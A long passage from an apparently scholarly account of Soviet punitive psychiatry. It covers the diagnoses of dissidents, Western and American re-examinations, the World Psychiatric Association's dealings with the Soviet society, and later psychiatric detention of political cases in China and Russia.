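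She told the Serbsky doctors that she was mentally fit. She did not deny the earlier episode, which she called a nervous illness. They nevertheless recorded "an absence of a critical appraisal of her own condition". Soviet psychiatrists used "critical appraisal" to mean roughly what others call insight. Their conclusion listed changes in her thinking, her emotions and her critical faculties as characteristic of schizophrenia. Her denial that she was mentally ill was thus part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

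Much of the rest of the report is a hostile biography. The doctors wrote that she had been "lazy" in the eighth class, dressed shabbily, been rude to her mother, and gone off to Georgia with a man she had known for a week. The literary scholar Rebecca Reich, who has studied such reports, argues in *State of Madness* that Soviet psychiatrists fitted dissidents' lives into ready-made stories about how an illness develops. In Gorbanevskaya's case, they had to describe an illness that lasted from 1955 to 1970, although for most of the 1960s she had rarely visited the clinic and had supported herself by translating. They wrote that her schizophrenia had progressed slowly "without evident aggravation", so an uneventful decade did not count against the diagnosis.

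In November 1969, a month before her arrest, a commission under Moscow's city psychiatrist had examined her and studied more than ten years of her medical records. It diagnosed a psychopathic personality with hysterical symptoms, found no grounds for diagnosing schizophrenia, and concluded that she did not need hospital treatment. Her earlier symptoms cannot explain why the Serbsky doctors disagreed, because both commissions had that history.

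The Serbsky report also remarks on how calm she was. She was not worried about her future, spoke in a monotone, and could not be bothered to write complaints to the prosecutor. In the Leningrad special hospital, the engineer Pyotr Lysak wrote complaints every day. According to Grigorenko, the staff put them in his file and used them as an excuse for further treatment. Different doctors dealt with the two patients, but a dissident who knew of both cases could not have told whether complaining or staying silent was more likely to be treated as a sign of illness.

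Doctors discounted Vladimir Borisov's opinions because he already had a psychiatric record. Borisov, an electrician, had spent several years in a special hospital after a charge under Article 70. In 1969 he signed an appeal to the United Nations, and two doctors fetched him from work in an ambulance. *Trial of Vladimir Borisov (Leningrad), 1969* (1969), in the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reports that one of them told him he was quite normal and had better change his "ideas about politics". When his wife objected that his opinions were not symptoms, the head of his hospital section said he was unlucky to be on the register. She said the same opinions might be normal in someone else but were "a sign of illness in your husband".

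That remark treats the illness as established and interprets everything else in light of it. But the section head's only evidence of illness was the register, and Borisov was on it because of his earlier political case. The *Chronicle* was on his side and probably got these conversations from him and his wife, but the official diagnosis that Fairbanks quoted to Congress has the same flaw. It cites his remark about the concentration camp and the sadists as an example of "a disturbed sense of orientation." Disorientation means not knowing where one is or what year it is, but Borisov knew where he was and was criticizing it.

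Several diagnoses did not rely on the patient's denial of illness. Fairbanks also quoted one in which psychiatrists diagnosed the dissident Edvard Kuznetsov with schizophrenia because he said there was no such thing as a Communist moral code and credited the code to the Bible. When Yesenin-Volpin insisted on his procedural rights during an examination in 1959, the psychiatrist took this as a symptom of paranoid schizophrenia. The published wording of Grigorenko's 1964 diagnosis mentions his reformist ideas but not his view of his own health.

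A psychiatrist might also say that a patient who seems well is hiding his symptoms. That accusation does not appear in Gorbanevskaya's report or in the quoted parts of these other diagnoses. An examiner diagnosing sluggish schizophrenia had little need for it, because the theory already predicted that the patient would seem nearly normal.

The strangest example concerns Konstantin Päts, who was president of Estonia when the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940. Van Voren writes that the authorities held him in the special hospital in Kazan from 1941, and that one symptom of his illness was his constant claim to be the president of Estonia. A doctor who meets a man claiming to be a president has good reason to suspect a delusion, since hardly anyone is one. But this claim was easy to check. The Soviet authorities could have replied that the office no longer existed, in which case Päts was disputing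 an annexation. (The story comes from a collection of dissident documents published in Frankfurt in 1971, so the wording may not be that of his doctors.)

### The terms of release

Courts sent dissidents they considered especially dangerous to special psychiatric hospitals, many of them former prisons. By 1969 there were six, in Kazan, Sychovka, Leningrad, Chernyakhovsk, Minsk and Dnepropetrovsk. The *Chronicle* reported that the hospitals housed political prisoners with seriously disturbed patients, allowed an hour's exercise a day, and gave large injections of the drugs Aminazin and Sulfazin to people who would not renounce their beliefs.

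A commission was supposed to re-examine each patient at least every six months, and only a court could end the treatment. Yesenin-Volpin testified that, to get a favourable finding, a patient usually had to agree that the hospital had been right to confine him, admit that his views had been wrong, and promise to conform in future. A doctor could call the first of these insight, but ordinary medicine does not require patients to renounce their political views or promise to conform.

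According to Grigorenko's wife, a commission at Chernyakhovsk asked him in January 1971 about the state of his convictions. He replied that "convictions are not gloves" and could not easily be changed. When he asked for a pen and paper, the doctors refused, saying that he would have thoughts and write them down, which was "counter-indicated" in his case. They also prolonged his treatment.

Lysak held out longer. Grigorenko and Yesenin-Volpin disagree about why the authorities confined him. Grigorenko says Lysak spoke up for some expelled students, and Yesenin-Volpin says he sent a lecturer written questions, such as why a free country jammed foreign radio broadcasts. According to Yesenin-Volpin, Lysak went on telling the hospital's psychiatrists that the broadcasts were being jammed, which was true, and after more than eight years they moved him to a colony for incurable patients. Both men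 say the hospital continued to hold him while he protested.

Some people got out without recanting fully. Grigorenko left the Leningrad hospital in 1965, after about fifteen months in custody, by conceding that his actions had been mistaken. Nobody asked him what the mistakes were, so he did not have to say he meant political ones. An investigator had sent a thief to the same hospital for refusing to give false evidence. An honest doctor got the thief's diagnosis annulled, but it took six years. Yesenin-Volpin left an ordinary hospital in 1968 after 95 scientists signed a letter on his behalf. He told the senators that protests had freed several people from ordinary hospitals but, so far, nobody from a special one.

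Dissidents usually kept their diagnosis after release. When doctors released Yesenin-Volpin, they recorded that his illness, in theory incurable, was in remission, so they could call any further protest a relapse.

The psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin examined seventeen people whom the authorities had confined or might confine, and concluded that their time in hospital matched the sentence they would otherwise have received. A charge under Article 190-1 usually led to about three years, and one under Article 70 to seven or more. The sample is small, and Borisov's first confinement and Grigorenko's, both under Article 70, were much shorter. Where the pattern holds, though, it is hard to explain medically, because the charge should not affect how long an illness lasts.

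Dissidents usually had to recant to get out of a special hospital, but not always. Nobody has counted how many left without recanting. Witnesses such as Grigorenko knew most about the people who were still inside, so they may have underestimated how often hospitals released people who refused.

### The dissenters' manual

Gluzman met Vladimir Bukovsky while both were prisoners. Bukovsky had been through these examinations himself, and Lunts had declared him insane in 1963 and sane four years later. In 1974 Gluzman and Bukovsky wrote *A Manual on Psychiatry for Dissenters* and dedicated it to Leonid Plyushch, a Ukrainian mathematician then in the special hospital in Dnepropetrovsk. *Samizdat Update, March 1975* (1975), in the *Chronicle of Current Events*, summarises the manual, which covers the law and basic psychiatric theory, has a section on the psychology of the psychiatrist, and recommends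 tactics for the examination. It aims to help readers avoid answers in which an examiner could find "symptoms".

Yesenin-Volpin said that examiners counted it against a person if he was too fond of "rationalizing", so arguing with them must have been risky. If the person refused to answer, they could record that it was difficult to establish contact with him. A 1973 Soviet textbook, which Gluzman quotes, gave a scientist's dominating ideas and a believer's "fantastic" ones as examples of overvalued ideas that could be symptoms of serious illness. The examples in a 1985 Soviet manual included an exceptional interest in philosophy, religion and art.

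Grigorenko had worked out similar tactics on his own by 1969. On the way to the Serbsky Institute, guards at a Moscow airport told him to get into a metal compartment in their van that was too small to sit upright in. He refused, and people nearby would have heard a scene. Then he remembered where he was probably going and climbed in quietly, so the doctors would have no grounds for calling him disturbed. At the institute, he would answer one doctor's questions only if he could write down the replies himself, because another doctor had distorted his replies in 1964. The commission found him ill despite these precautions.

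The manual is good evidence of what Bukovsky and Gluzman, both experienced, thought examiners were looking for. It is weaker evidence of what decided a case, since they could not see any instructions the examiners may have had. They evidently believed that a dissident's answers made some difference, because they would have had no advice to give if examiners counted every answer as a symptom. They did not promise that the advice would work, and they included a section on how to behave in a psychiatric hospital. They also wanted to counter the belief that resistance was hopeless, which they blamed for a recent run of recantations.

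### How many people?

Van Voren reports three counts that give some idea of the scale. The last two come from the International Association on the Political Use of Psychiatry, which he helped to run.

| Count | Whom it includes | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 370 | People sent to the Serbsky's political department from 1961 on, 309 of them charged under Article 70 and 61 under Article 190-1 | Dissidents charged with something else, and those examined elsewhere |
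| 340 | Victims listed in a biographical dictionary of 1990 | Anyone on whom the compilers had too little information |
| Over 1,000 | Victims in the association's archives, with details such as name, date of birth and hospital | People whom the dissident movement never heard of |

The first count, from F. V. Kondratiev, who worked at the Serbsky Institute, is of people sent for examination. The institute diagnosed fewer than 370 of them, because it found some political prisoners sane, including Grimm. But Kondratiev acknowledged that the authorities also charged dissidents with offences such as hooliganism, and that the true number might be higher.

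The KGB's figures suggest that Kondratiev missed many cases. At a meeting in Berlin in April 1976, the KGB told the East German security police that it had arrested 124 people for slandering the state or anti-Soviet propaganda in 1973 and 89 in 1974, and that half of them were mentally ill. If this refers to both years, that is about 106 people, or more than a quarter of Kondratiev's total for over three decades. Five months later, the KGB dismissed the Western reports of psychiatric abuse as "blatant insinuations" in a secret memorandum, which the Bukovsky Archive published as *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017).

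The association's list of over a thousand people depended on what dissidents managed to send abroad. Campaigners believed the people on it were sane, but some may have been ill. The dissidents listed in the *Chronicle* included Ilja Ripss, a 20-year-old mathematician who had set fire to his clothes in a square in Riga to protest against the occupation of Czechoslovakia. Doctors in any country would have wanted to examine him, though that would not have justified sending him to a special hospital.

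The list also leaves out most of the people whom hospitals held for shorter periods because they had quarrelled with a local official or behaved oddly. Van Voren thinks this group was much larger, and Gluzman calls the KGB's cases the tip of the iceberg. In Tomsk in 1971, a hospital director told staff to expect a great many patients around the anniversary of the revolution. The director diagnosed them in advance with "paranoid schizophrenia" and said that their papers would have a special mark and that the hospital was to admit them all, however many there were.

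In January 1970, the head of the KGB sent the country's leaders a report from the Krasnodar region. It said that 11,000 to 12,000 people there needed hospital treatment and that the region had 3,785 beds. Most of these people were probably ordinary patients, although the report also included some who had tried to leave the country, meet foreigners or found a political party. The difference between the two figures therefore shouldn't be added to the count of dissidents.

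The Bukovsky Archive's *The abuse of psychiatry* reports that when the government began to release political prisoners in 1987, a third of them were in psychiatric prison hospitals. Hospital stays had no fixed end, so patients may have accumulated while people in the camps finished their sentences and went home. Courts could therefore have originally sent well under a third of dissidents to hospital.

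## Independent re-examinations of diagnosed dissidents

Leonid Plyushch, the mathematician to whom Gluzman and Bukovsky dedicated their manual, asked for a second opinion while in prison in Moscow. He wanted doctors to observe him in hospital and run objective tests, alongside a psychiatrist he or his wife trusted. Instead, Snezhnevsky came to the prison with a commission. Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …*, quotes Plyushch's account of the meeting, in which Snezhnevsky told him that brain recordings, tests and biochemistry proved nothing, and asked why he distrusted doctors he did not know. Plyushch replied that he knew them from the underground press.

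Snezhnevsky was right that no laboratory test could detect schizophrenia, so Plyushch's diagnosis depended on the judgement of psychiatrists the state had chosen. Between the late 1960s and the 1990s, several people outside that system found ways to check its diagnoses.

### Checks on Soviet diagnosis in general

The World Health Organization's pilot study, which started in 1967, was an early check on Moscow's diagnoses. Psychiatrists at each centre interviewed their own patients and recorded the symptoms in a standard form, and a computer program then applied the same rules to every centre. The program reclassified many of Moscow's schizophrenia cases. Moscow's own doctors had recorded the symptoms it used, so foreign interviewers can't have caused the discrepancy by overlooking something.

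But the program could only apply the rules its designers gave it. Snezhnevsky's school diagnosed patients partly by how an illness developed over many years, and one interview reveals little about that. The study also covered ordinary patients, so it could show that Moscow's definition was unusually broad but not that anyone had used it politically.

Merskey and Shafran reviewed 37 articles from 1978 and 27 from 1983, all from a journal that Snezhnevsky edited. In their review, published in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 1986, they doubted many of the diagnoses and thought a Western journal would have returned most of the articles for radical revision. Van Voren quotes their complaint that some passages baffled even Soviet-trained doctors who were native Russian speakers.

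The outside reviewers relied on other people's descriptions of patients they had never met. But the Soviet researchers had chosen those cases to show their colleagues what the illness looked like. If the published cases looked like anxiety or depression to an outsider, the unpublished ones were probably no more convincing as examples of the illness.

### Examining the dissidents

In October 1973, thirteen Western psychiatrists visited the Serbsky Institute after a conference. According to *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* (Kosenko and Steger, 2023), the visitors looked at the records of six prominent dissidents and took part in examining a seventh, whom their hosts presented as a "typical case". They reached no firm conclusion, but rumours then spread in the Soviet Union that they had confirmed the diagnoses.

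One of the visitors, the British psychiatrist John Wing, wrote the next year that he would diagnose a personality disorder where the Soviets diagnosed schizophrenia, and no disorder in people hospitalized only for devising alternatives to Marxism. The German psychiatrist Walter von Baeyer studied Grigorenko's case and found that his ideas lacked the "absurd, bizarre, or egocentric" character one would expect of a paranoid delusion. Von Baeyer's argument is useful because it concerns what Grigorenko believed and doesn't depend on whether he thought himself well.

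Koryagin examined seventeen people inside the Soviet Union. They could use his findings to contest an official diagnosis, or to show people abroad that a hospital was holding someone without medical reason. He belonged to a dissident commission on psychiatric abuse, and people probably came to him expecting a sympathetic hearing. The authorities sentenced him to fourteen years of camp and exile, and he served six. His punishment probably deterred most other Soviet psychiatrists from repeating his work.

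Grigorenko got a second opinion in the United States. A team that included Alan Stone, who proposed the "thank you" theory, found no mental illness in him and nothing in his history to suggest an earlier one. The psychiatrist Walter Reich described the examination in *The New York Times Magazine* in May 1979, and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs later reprinted his article. The examiners knew who Grigorenko was, and they saw him almost a decade after the Moscow commission did, so he could have recovered in between. But the hardened arteries that the Serbsky doctors diagnosed in 1964 should have been worse by age 71, and the Tashkent commission had already reached the same conclusion as the Americans in 1969.

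In the mid-1990s, the Ukrainian psychiatrist Ada Korotenko took part in a study of sixty former victims. She interviewed them, compared their state of mind with their original diagnoses, and concluded that the hospitals had held them for non-medical reasons. The researchers chose people already known as victims and saw them years later, so the study can't show how often Soviet psychiatrists were wrong. But Korotenko had worked in Soviet psychiatry herself, so her disagreement with the old diagnoses is harder to dismiss as a foreigner's unfamiliarity with Soviet medicine.

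### The American delegation of 1989

By the late 1980s, the Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted to improve the country's reputation on human rights. Over the objections of the psychiatric leadership, the government agreed to let a team from the United States examine suspected victims. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says* reports that the hospital visits ran from 26 February to 12 March 1989. The team had 26 members, including 14 psychiatrists, two lawyers and six interpreters. According to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* (1990), the team chose the patients itself and named the four hospitals it wanted to inspect only a week before arriving.

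Months before the visit, the Americans had given the Soviets a list of 37 patients. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR* reports that the American Psychiatric Association had wanted to use only names it had verified, but the State Department pressed it to add others. Four of the 37 dropped out, including one who had emigrated and another, Mikhail Ivankov, who had died. Ivankov was a sailor who had spent more than thirty years in psychiatric hospitals. Of the other 33, the Soviet authorities discharged 17 before or during the visit.

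Human Rights Watch treats these discharges as an admission that the hospitals had held people unjustly. The discharges don't prove this, because a government might also release patients who are still ill to avoid embarrassment. But it is hard to believe that seventeen people who needed hospital care all recovered soon after Americans asked to see them.

The American delegation interviewed 27 people, 15 of whom were in hospital and 12 of whom had recently left. Darrel Regier, the team's scientific director, told a congressional commission that Soviet psychiatrists had diagnosed 24 of the 27 with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. The Americans made their own diagnoses by American and international criteria and compared them with the Soviet diagnoses.

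The team found that nine of the 15 patients in hospital had severe psychotic disorders and five had no mental disorder. Human Rights Watch counts a sixth without a disorder, a Ukrainian dissident called Anatoly Ilchenko, but *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* puts the total at five, which leaves one patient in neither group. Of the 12 who had left hospital, the team concluded that 11 had been there for essentially political reasons, such as handing out banned literature.

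Most of the nine psychotic patients came from the State Department's additions to the list. The authorities had also just discharged seventeen people, presumably the healthiest first. Nine of fifteen is therefore a poor guide to how many political patients were really ill. The five who were well are also a poor basis for estimating a national rate, because the Americans had sought out suspicious cases. The delegation warned that its sample was small.

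The examiners knew why each person was on the list, which may have made them readier to find him sane. Other pressures worked in the opposite direction. Reddaway (1989), a member of the delegation, writes in *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* that patients in two special hospitals said they had been warned not to criticise the hospitals. In Kazan, two young psychiatrists came to the Americans' hotel to tell them what the hospital had concealed, and the hospital's deputy director threw the psychiatrists out.

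Alexander Churkin, the Health Ministry's chief psychiatrist, said that if the Americans disagreed with a diagnosis, "it will not change the subsequent treatment of the patient". But within months, four of the five hospital patients the Americans had found well were free, and the fifth had moved from a special hospital to an ordinary one. According to Human Rights Watch, the four were released in October, when the World Psychiatric Association was about to vote on readmitting the Soviets.

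### Hyperdiagnosis

The delegation used the word *hyperdiagnosis* for stretching diagnostic categories to cover normal behaviour. It was most obvious in the large number of schizophrenia diagnoses, but it also affected other diagnoses. Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* quotes two examples from the delegation's report. One was "unitary activity", which meant strong commitment to a single cause such as political reform. The other was "failure to adapt to society", which doctors applied to a man because of his "inability to live in society without being subjected to arrest for his behavior", thereby treating his arrests as evidence of illness.

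The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say* reports Regier's description of people whom the police had arrested for political activity. They were not confused, impaired or illogical, but Soviet doctors had diagnosed them as severely ill because of "delusions of reformism" or "anti-Soviet thoughts". In the pilot study, the two sides might simply have drawn the boundary of schizophrenia in different places, but here the Soviet doctors had listed political opinions as symptoms.

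Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia, defended this approach in a meeting with an American delegation in March 1989. Van Voren (2021) reports in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* that Smulevich said 38.1% of people with schizophrenia had the sluggish form and that all dissidents could receive the diagnosis. He said that one alleged victim had fought for freedom and written books about it at the expense of everything else, so that "his life became unbalanced". The remarks van Voren quotes include no mention of problems such as the man giving up food or sleep for his cause, which might reasonably worry a psychiatrist.

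In its official reply, the Soviet government conceded that mental institutions might still have shortcomings, but suggested that the Americans had erred by taking every patient's statements at face value. An examiner who did that could miss a delusion or a well-hidden illness. But the Americans judged nine of the fifteen hospital patients psychotic, so they can hardly have believed everything they heard. Also, Soviet doctors, not the patients, had reported the political "symptoms."

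The Foreign Ministry, which had drafted this reply, otherwise accepted most of the findings but denied that any abuse had been deliberate and systematic. Soviet psychiatrists were less frank at home. One senior official told the news agency TASS that the Americans had found nobody in hospital for political reasons. In November 1989, Georgy Morozov, the director of the Serbsky Institute, told a Moscow audience that the Americans merely had "some doubts" about some diagnoses. Several people in the audience protested, though they could not easily have checked his account because no Soviet publisher had printed the American report.

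### Did the psychiatrists believe their diagnoses?

Hyperdiagnosis could be either an honest mistake or deliberate, and the Soviet leadership found it convenient to call it a mistake. Reddaway reports that when leading psychiatrists admitted anything, they blamed a few overcautious colleagues for "hyperdiagnoses" and said new laws had solved the problem. After the 1989 congress in Athens, the secretary of the official psychiatric society said that many incompetent psychiatrists had regarded dissent as a sign of mental disease.

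Some psychiatrists clearly knew that such diagnoses were not genuine. Yakov Landau, of the Serbsky Institute, said on Polish television in 2001 that the KGB expected his institute to do as it asked, "and we knew what they expected". In 1989 the newspaper *Izvestiya* described the case of Yu. I. Sobolev, a former director of a timber yard who had said something undesirable at an election meeting. A party official telephoned the police, and the deputy police chief telephoned a psychiatrist, V. F. Kamalov, who committed Sobolev to hospital without ever seeing him. "What's one to do, if one's given an order?" Kamalov asked the reporter. Reddaway answers that many Soviet psychiatrists in the same position quietly found ways to avoid taking part.

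Korotenko found the names of former colleagues and even friends under the diagnoses of the sixty victims, and she realised that she could have written those diagnoses herself. This is only her recollection, but it does not flatter her, so she had little reason to invent it. Van Voren suggests that many psychiatrists could think of no explanation except illness for why a man would give up his career and family for an idea. Believing that he was ill also spared them from asking why they kept quiet.

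People still disagree about Snezhnevsky. Two psychiatrists who worked at his research centre called him a talented scientist and "an amoral politician". They thought he carried out the repression submissively so that he could continue his research, but did not design it. He must have known how others used his theory, since he himself examined dissidents such as Plyushch. Schacht writes that the question of intent remains contested. Van Voren believes that a core group knew what it was doing while many other psychiatrists did not, which fits both Landau's statement and Korotenko's.

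A sincere doctor could still misdiagnose every dissident she examined if her teachers had taught her that a passion for reform was a symptom. Each new case would seem to confirm what they had said. She would also have had trouble discovering the mistake by reading, because Western journals were scarce and libraries kept many of them in closed collections. Schacht found that Soviet experts had even altered the World Health Organization's international classification of diseases for use at home. They rearranged the section on schizophrenia so that the sluggish form would look like an accepted international category to any doctor who checked.

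### A diagnosis nobody below could change

The informal ranking of Soviet psychiatric institutions made these mistakes harder to correct. For many years, a lower institution had to follow a diagnosis from a higher one, and hardly any institution ranked above the Serbsky.

This rule made a diagnosis look better supported than it was. Suppose psychiatrists are four times as likely to diagnose illness in an ill person as in a well one. If three of them independently diagnose a man as ill, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If the second and third have to copy the first, the ratio is still 4, although the man's file contains three diagnoses.

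A doctor in a provincial hospital might also have lacked the training to object. Gluzman explained this to William Carpenter, an American psychiatrist who interviewed recently released patients with the 1989 delegation. Carpenter recalled that when a patient arrived with a diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia, "there was no one with the capacity to question it". The law required a review twice a year, but the delegation reported that these reviews usually took less than ten minutes and involved no independent decision.

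Carpenter thought none of the people his group saw had schizophrenia or any other psychotic illness, although some had milder symptoms. He best remembered a robust, assertive man in his fifties. Carpenter said one could have suspected the man of grandiosity, but in another country he might have made a charismatic politician.

But Carpenter doubts that the concept of sluggish schizophrenia was to blame. He argues that the Soviets could have used any diagnostic manual, including the American DSM, because no system can stop a doctor who is determined to misuse it. He is probably right about doctors like Kamalov, who committed a man without meeting him and did not need a theory to do so. The argument applies less well to doctors like Korotenko, who might not have made the same mistakes with a narrower definition. Clear criteria also help to expose misuse afterwards. Almost anyone could meet the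 Soviet definition of mental disorder, but the delegation could show that five hospital patients met no American or international one.

### The World Psychiatric Association

Bukovsky smuggled copies of psychiatric reports on well-known dissidents to the West in 1971. At the World Psychiatric Association's congress in Mexico City that year, delegates said they needed fuller documentation before taking a position. In 1973, the German psychiatrist Gerd Huber suggested that Western visitors ask the Soviets to let an international commission examine the dissidents. The association's secretary general refused, saying that no national society had complained.

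At its 1977 congress in Honolulu, the association condemned the political abuse of psychiatry in the Soviet Union and adopted its first code of ethics, the Declaration of Hawaii, which forbids psychiatrists to use their profession to mistreat people. According to a Soviet document in the Bukovsky Archive's *World Psychiatric Congress* (2017), Snezhnevsky, Morozov and others then travelled to meetings in both German states, Switzerland and Hungary to explain "the real nature of events".

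Western psychiatric societies kept sending the Soviets lists of patients they believed to be sane and asking for the evidence for their diagnoses. The Soviets supplied only superficial information. In January 1983, facing likely expulsion, the Soviet society left the World Psychiatric Association and complained of a "slanderous campaign".

By 1989 the Soviet psychiatric society wanted to rejoin the World Psychiatric Association. The American delegation did not publish its report until July, partly because its members disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen, and by then many national societies had already decided how to vote. At the congress in Athens in October, Gluzman debated the Soviet delegates, who denied any political abuse. Yury Reshetov, a Foreign Ministry official negotiating for them, would at first say only that abuse "could have taken place". Western delegates told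 him that the Soviets would have to acknowledge the abuse or stay out. He eventually agreed to a statement that earlier political conditions had created an environment in which abuse occurred "for non-medical, including political, reasons".

The Soviet psychiatrists had not written this statement, and they needed it to rejoin the association. It is therefore weak evidence of what they believed, just as a patient's agreement is weak evidence when he needs it to go home. A week after the vote, one of their representatives asked the association to change "occurred" to "may have occurred" and to delete "political" before "conditions", but the association refused.

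The members had voted by 291 to 45, with 19 abstentions, to readmit the Soviet society on conditions. A review committee was to visit within a year, and if it found that political abuse was continuing, the association would hold a special meeting to consider suspending the society. Koryagin resigned his membership in protest. The review team visited in 1991.

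## Psychiatric detention of complainants in China, Russia and Germany

Soviet psychiatrists worked in a one-party state, under security police whom few dared refuse, and with a diagnosis that could fit almost anyone. Doctors elsewhere have helped to confine people who complained or protested when some of these conditions, or in one German case all of them, were missing.

### Political cases in Chinese hospitals

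In late 1989 Robin Munro, a China researcher for Human Rights Watch, read a Chinese legal textbook that described a group of criminal suspects examined by psychiatrists. It classed about 12% of them as "political cases". He then searched Chinese psychiatric journals and textbooks, most of them printed in tiny runs. In *Political Psychiatry in Post-Mao China and its Origins in the Cultural Revolution*, Munro (2002) concludes that since the late 1950s the police had been sending some of the people they arrested for dissent to psychiatrists, who found many of them insane. Most of these people were then held indefinitely in closed wards, often in *Ankang* hospitals, which the police run for mentally ill offenders. China had 20 such hospitals at the time.

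The largest set of figures comes from Jia Yicheng, China's senior forensic psychiatrist, who pooled twelve local studies of criminal suspects sent for examination:

| Period | Suspects examined | Political cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1976 | 5,680 | 1,562 | 27.5% |
| 1981 to 1986 | 2,019 | 59 | 2.9% |

The table counts the people psychiatrists examined and doesn't show how many they found insane. The share of political cases fell far too fast for any change in the nation's mental health to explain. The first period includes the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed enemies of socialism, when the police arrested huge numbers of people for things they had said. Other Chinese studies from the 1980s gave higher figures than Jia's, mostly 10 to 15% according to Munro.

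Three psychiatrists at the Ankang hospital in Hangzhou reported 41 political admissions between 1978 and 1989. Admissions peaked in 1978 and 1989, when there were large pro-democracy protests. Their percentages imply only about seven patients in 1978 and six in 1989, against an average of three or four a year, which is weak evidence of a trend. But one would expect a rise in those years if admissions depended on how many protesters the police arrested.

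The Chinese texts gave an unusual reason for thinking protesters insane, that a sane dissident hides. They say that someone who signs his real name to a poster and does not run away shows a "lack of any instinct for self-preservation". One text adds that mentally ill protesters admit everything frankly as soon as the police catch them. A protester's honesty about what he had done could therefore count as evidence of madness, even if nobody asked whether he thought he was ill. Munro suspects that the police sincerely believed this. But courage would produce the same behaviour, as Grigorenko pointed out when Alan Stone examined him in America. He said he was "probably a madman" if being ready to risk one's life was evidence of mental illness.

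Chinese doctors did sometimes cite a patient's view of himself. Human Rights Watch, which published a longer version of Munro's study, gives the example of Chen Lining, a Communist Party member who criticised the policies of President Liu Shaoqi. The authorities put him in mental hospitals seven times between 1962 and 1966. In 1964 a psychiatrist noted that Chen's thinking was clear and that he answered questions appropriately, but that he "lacks self-knowledge" and did not understand why he was under criminal investigation. The provisional diagnosis was paranoid schizophrenia, although a sane man who thought he had done nothing wrong would also have lacked this kind of insight.

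Chen was freed because of a change in politics, not a new examination. By January 1967 Mao had turned against Liu, so Chen's criticisms were now politically acceptable. Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, proclaimed him the "Madman of the New Era".

In a Mao-era police institution in Shanghai, some political prisoners pretended to be mad to avoid execution. One prisoner, whom Munro calls Mr. C, refused to pretend, and the warders considered him indisputably insane because he said he was sane. If most of the sane prisoners there were pretending to be mad, his claim was some evidence of illness, but it also meant he could not tell the truth and be believed.

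### The dispute over Munro's evidence

Stone (2002), in *Psychiatrists on the Side of the Angels*, accepts that China violated the rights of dissidents and believers but thinks Munro misread ordinary clinical writing. Psychiatrists everywhere meet patients whose delusions are about politics, and a hospital in Washington had a special category for "White House cases". Stone complains that Munro had not visited Chinese hospitals or talked to their psychiatrists, and that he combined studies of very different groups to get his percentages. Two other critics, Sing Lee and Arthur Kleinman, wrote that Munro relied entirely on indirect and biased accounts.

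Munro answered that nearly all his evidence came from China's own professional literature. He could also quote Jia, who wrote in 1998 that practices like the Soviet ones had "also occurred in certain parts of China". This makes it hard to dismiss his whole account as a foreigner's misreading.

Stone is right that a textbook summary cannot show whether a patient was well. Munro concedes this and says some, or perhaps even many, of the detainees may have been ill. Only outside examiners with full access to the hospitals could settle the question. But some of the passages are hard to defend as clinical writing. A 1994 textbook illustrates "political mania" with a middle-aged man who resigned from his job to research "modern humanism". He sent enormous manuscripts to newspapers and journals, and when they rejected them, he asked some foreigners to publish his work abroad. He may have had other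 symptoms, but the author chose these to teach people to recognise the illness.

Munro also argues that it doesn't matter whether the detainees were ill, because peaceful speech should not be a crime. A Beijing court once took the same view when it wrote to a man named Lu, who had gone insane in solitary confinement. It said that hostile political language should never be grounds for a charge of counterrevolution, whether he had been sane or insane. This is a good reason not to arrest people like Lu, but it doesn't establish whether a diagnosis was correct.

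Munro and his critics disagreed most sharply about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999. Its followers reported that the police were putting them in psychiatric hospitals. Stone points out that they were mostly sent to ordinary hospitals, without a court or a verdict of insanity, so the cases don't support Munro's account of forensic psychiatry. Munro agrees that they differ from the Ankang cases. In one account from the movement's supporters abroad, a hospital at first refused to admit a woman but gave way to official pressure. A doctor told her family that she had no mental illness, but "because the police sent her here, we have to give her medicines". If this account is accurate, it supports Stone's sympathy for frightened doctors and means that the hospital could hold her without a diagnosis, so her own view of her health was irrelevant.

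Chinese authorities have also put *petitioners* in psychiatric hospitals. These are people who travel to Beijing or a provincial capital to complain about local officials. Munro notes, in conclusions published by Human Rights Watch, that the official figures on political cases leave them out. In 2022 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders described 99 people, mostly petitioners, whom the authorities had put in psychiatric hospitals a total of 144 times between 2015 and 2021. Its evidence came largely from victims' accounts collected by a Chinese activist group. In 2025 the BBC reported the case of Zhang Junjie, who had protested outside his university at 17. Within days he was in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors treated him for schizophrenia. Reports like these seldom include medical notes, so nobody can say how often doctors cited a petitioner's denial of illness as a symptom.

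### Opponents of the war in Ukraine

Russian courts have ordered more political defendants into compulsory psychiatric treatment since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. There are no reliable official figures, so the counts come from activists and journalists. Meduza's *Has Russian punitive psychiatry returned?* (2026) cites a count of at least 84 defendants since 2022 by the Russian legal aid group OVD-Info. As of June 2026, OVD-Info counted 63 people under compulsory treatment and the human rights organisation Memorial counted 57, according to *Russia Increasingly Uses Forced Psychiatric Treatment to Silence Political Dissent*, the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media's summary of a Moscow Times report.

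Earlier counts used other methods. Van Voren documented about 23 cases a year from 2022, up from about five a year between 2015 and 2021, according to Reuters' *In Russia dozens of dissenters are held as psychiatric patients*. The investigative outlet Agentstvo combined data from three rights groups and found seven orders in 2021 and 25 in 2023. OVD-Info explained the increase by saying that courts were only then deciding anti-war cases begun in 2022, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Safonova (2024), in *‘Compulsory medical measures’ How punitive psychiatry returned to Russia in wartime*, reports at least 86 orders by August 2024, based on online court records. That is more than OVD-Info's total two years later, so the lists must either miss cases or use different definitions of a political case.

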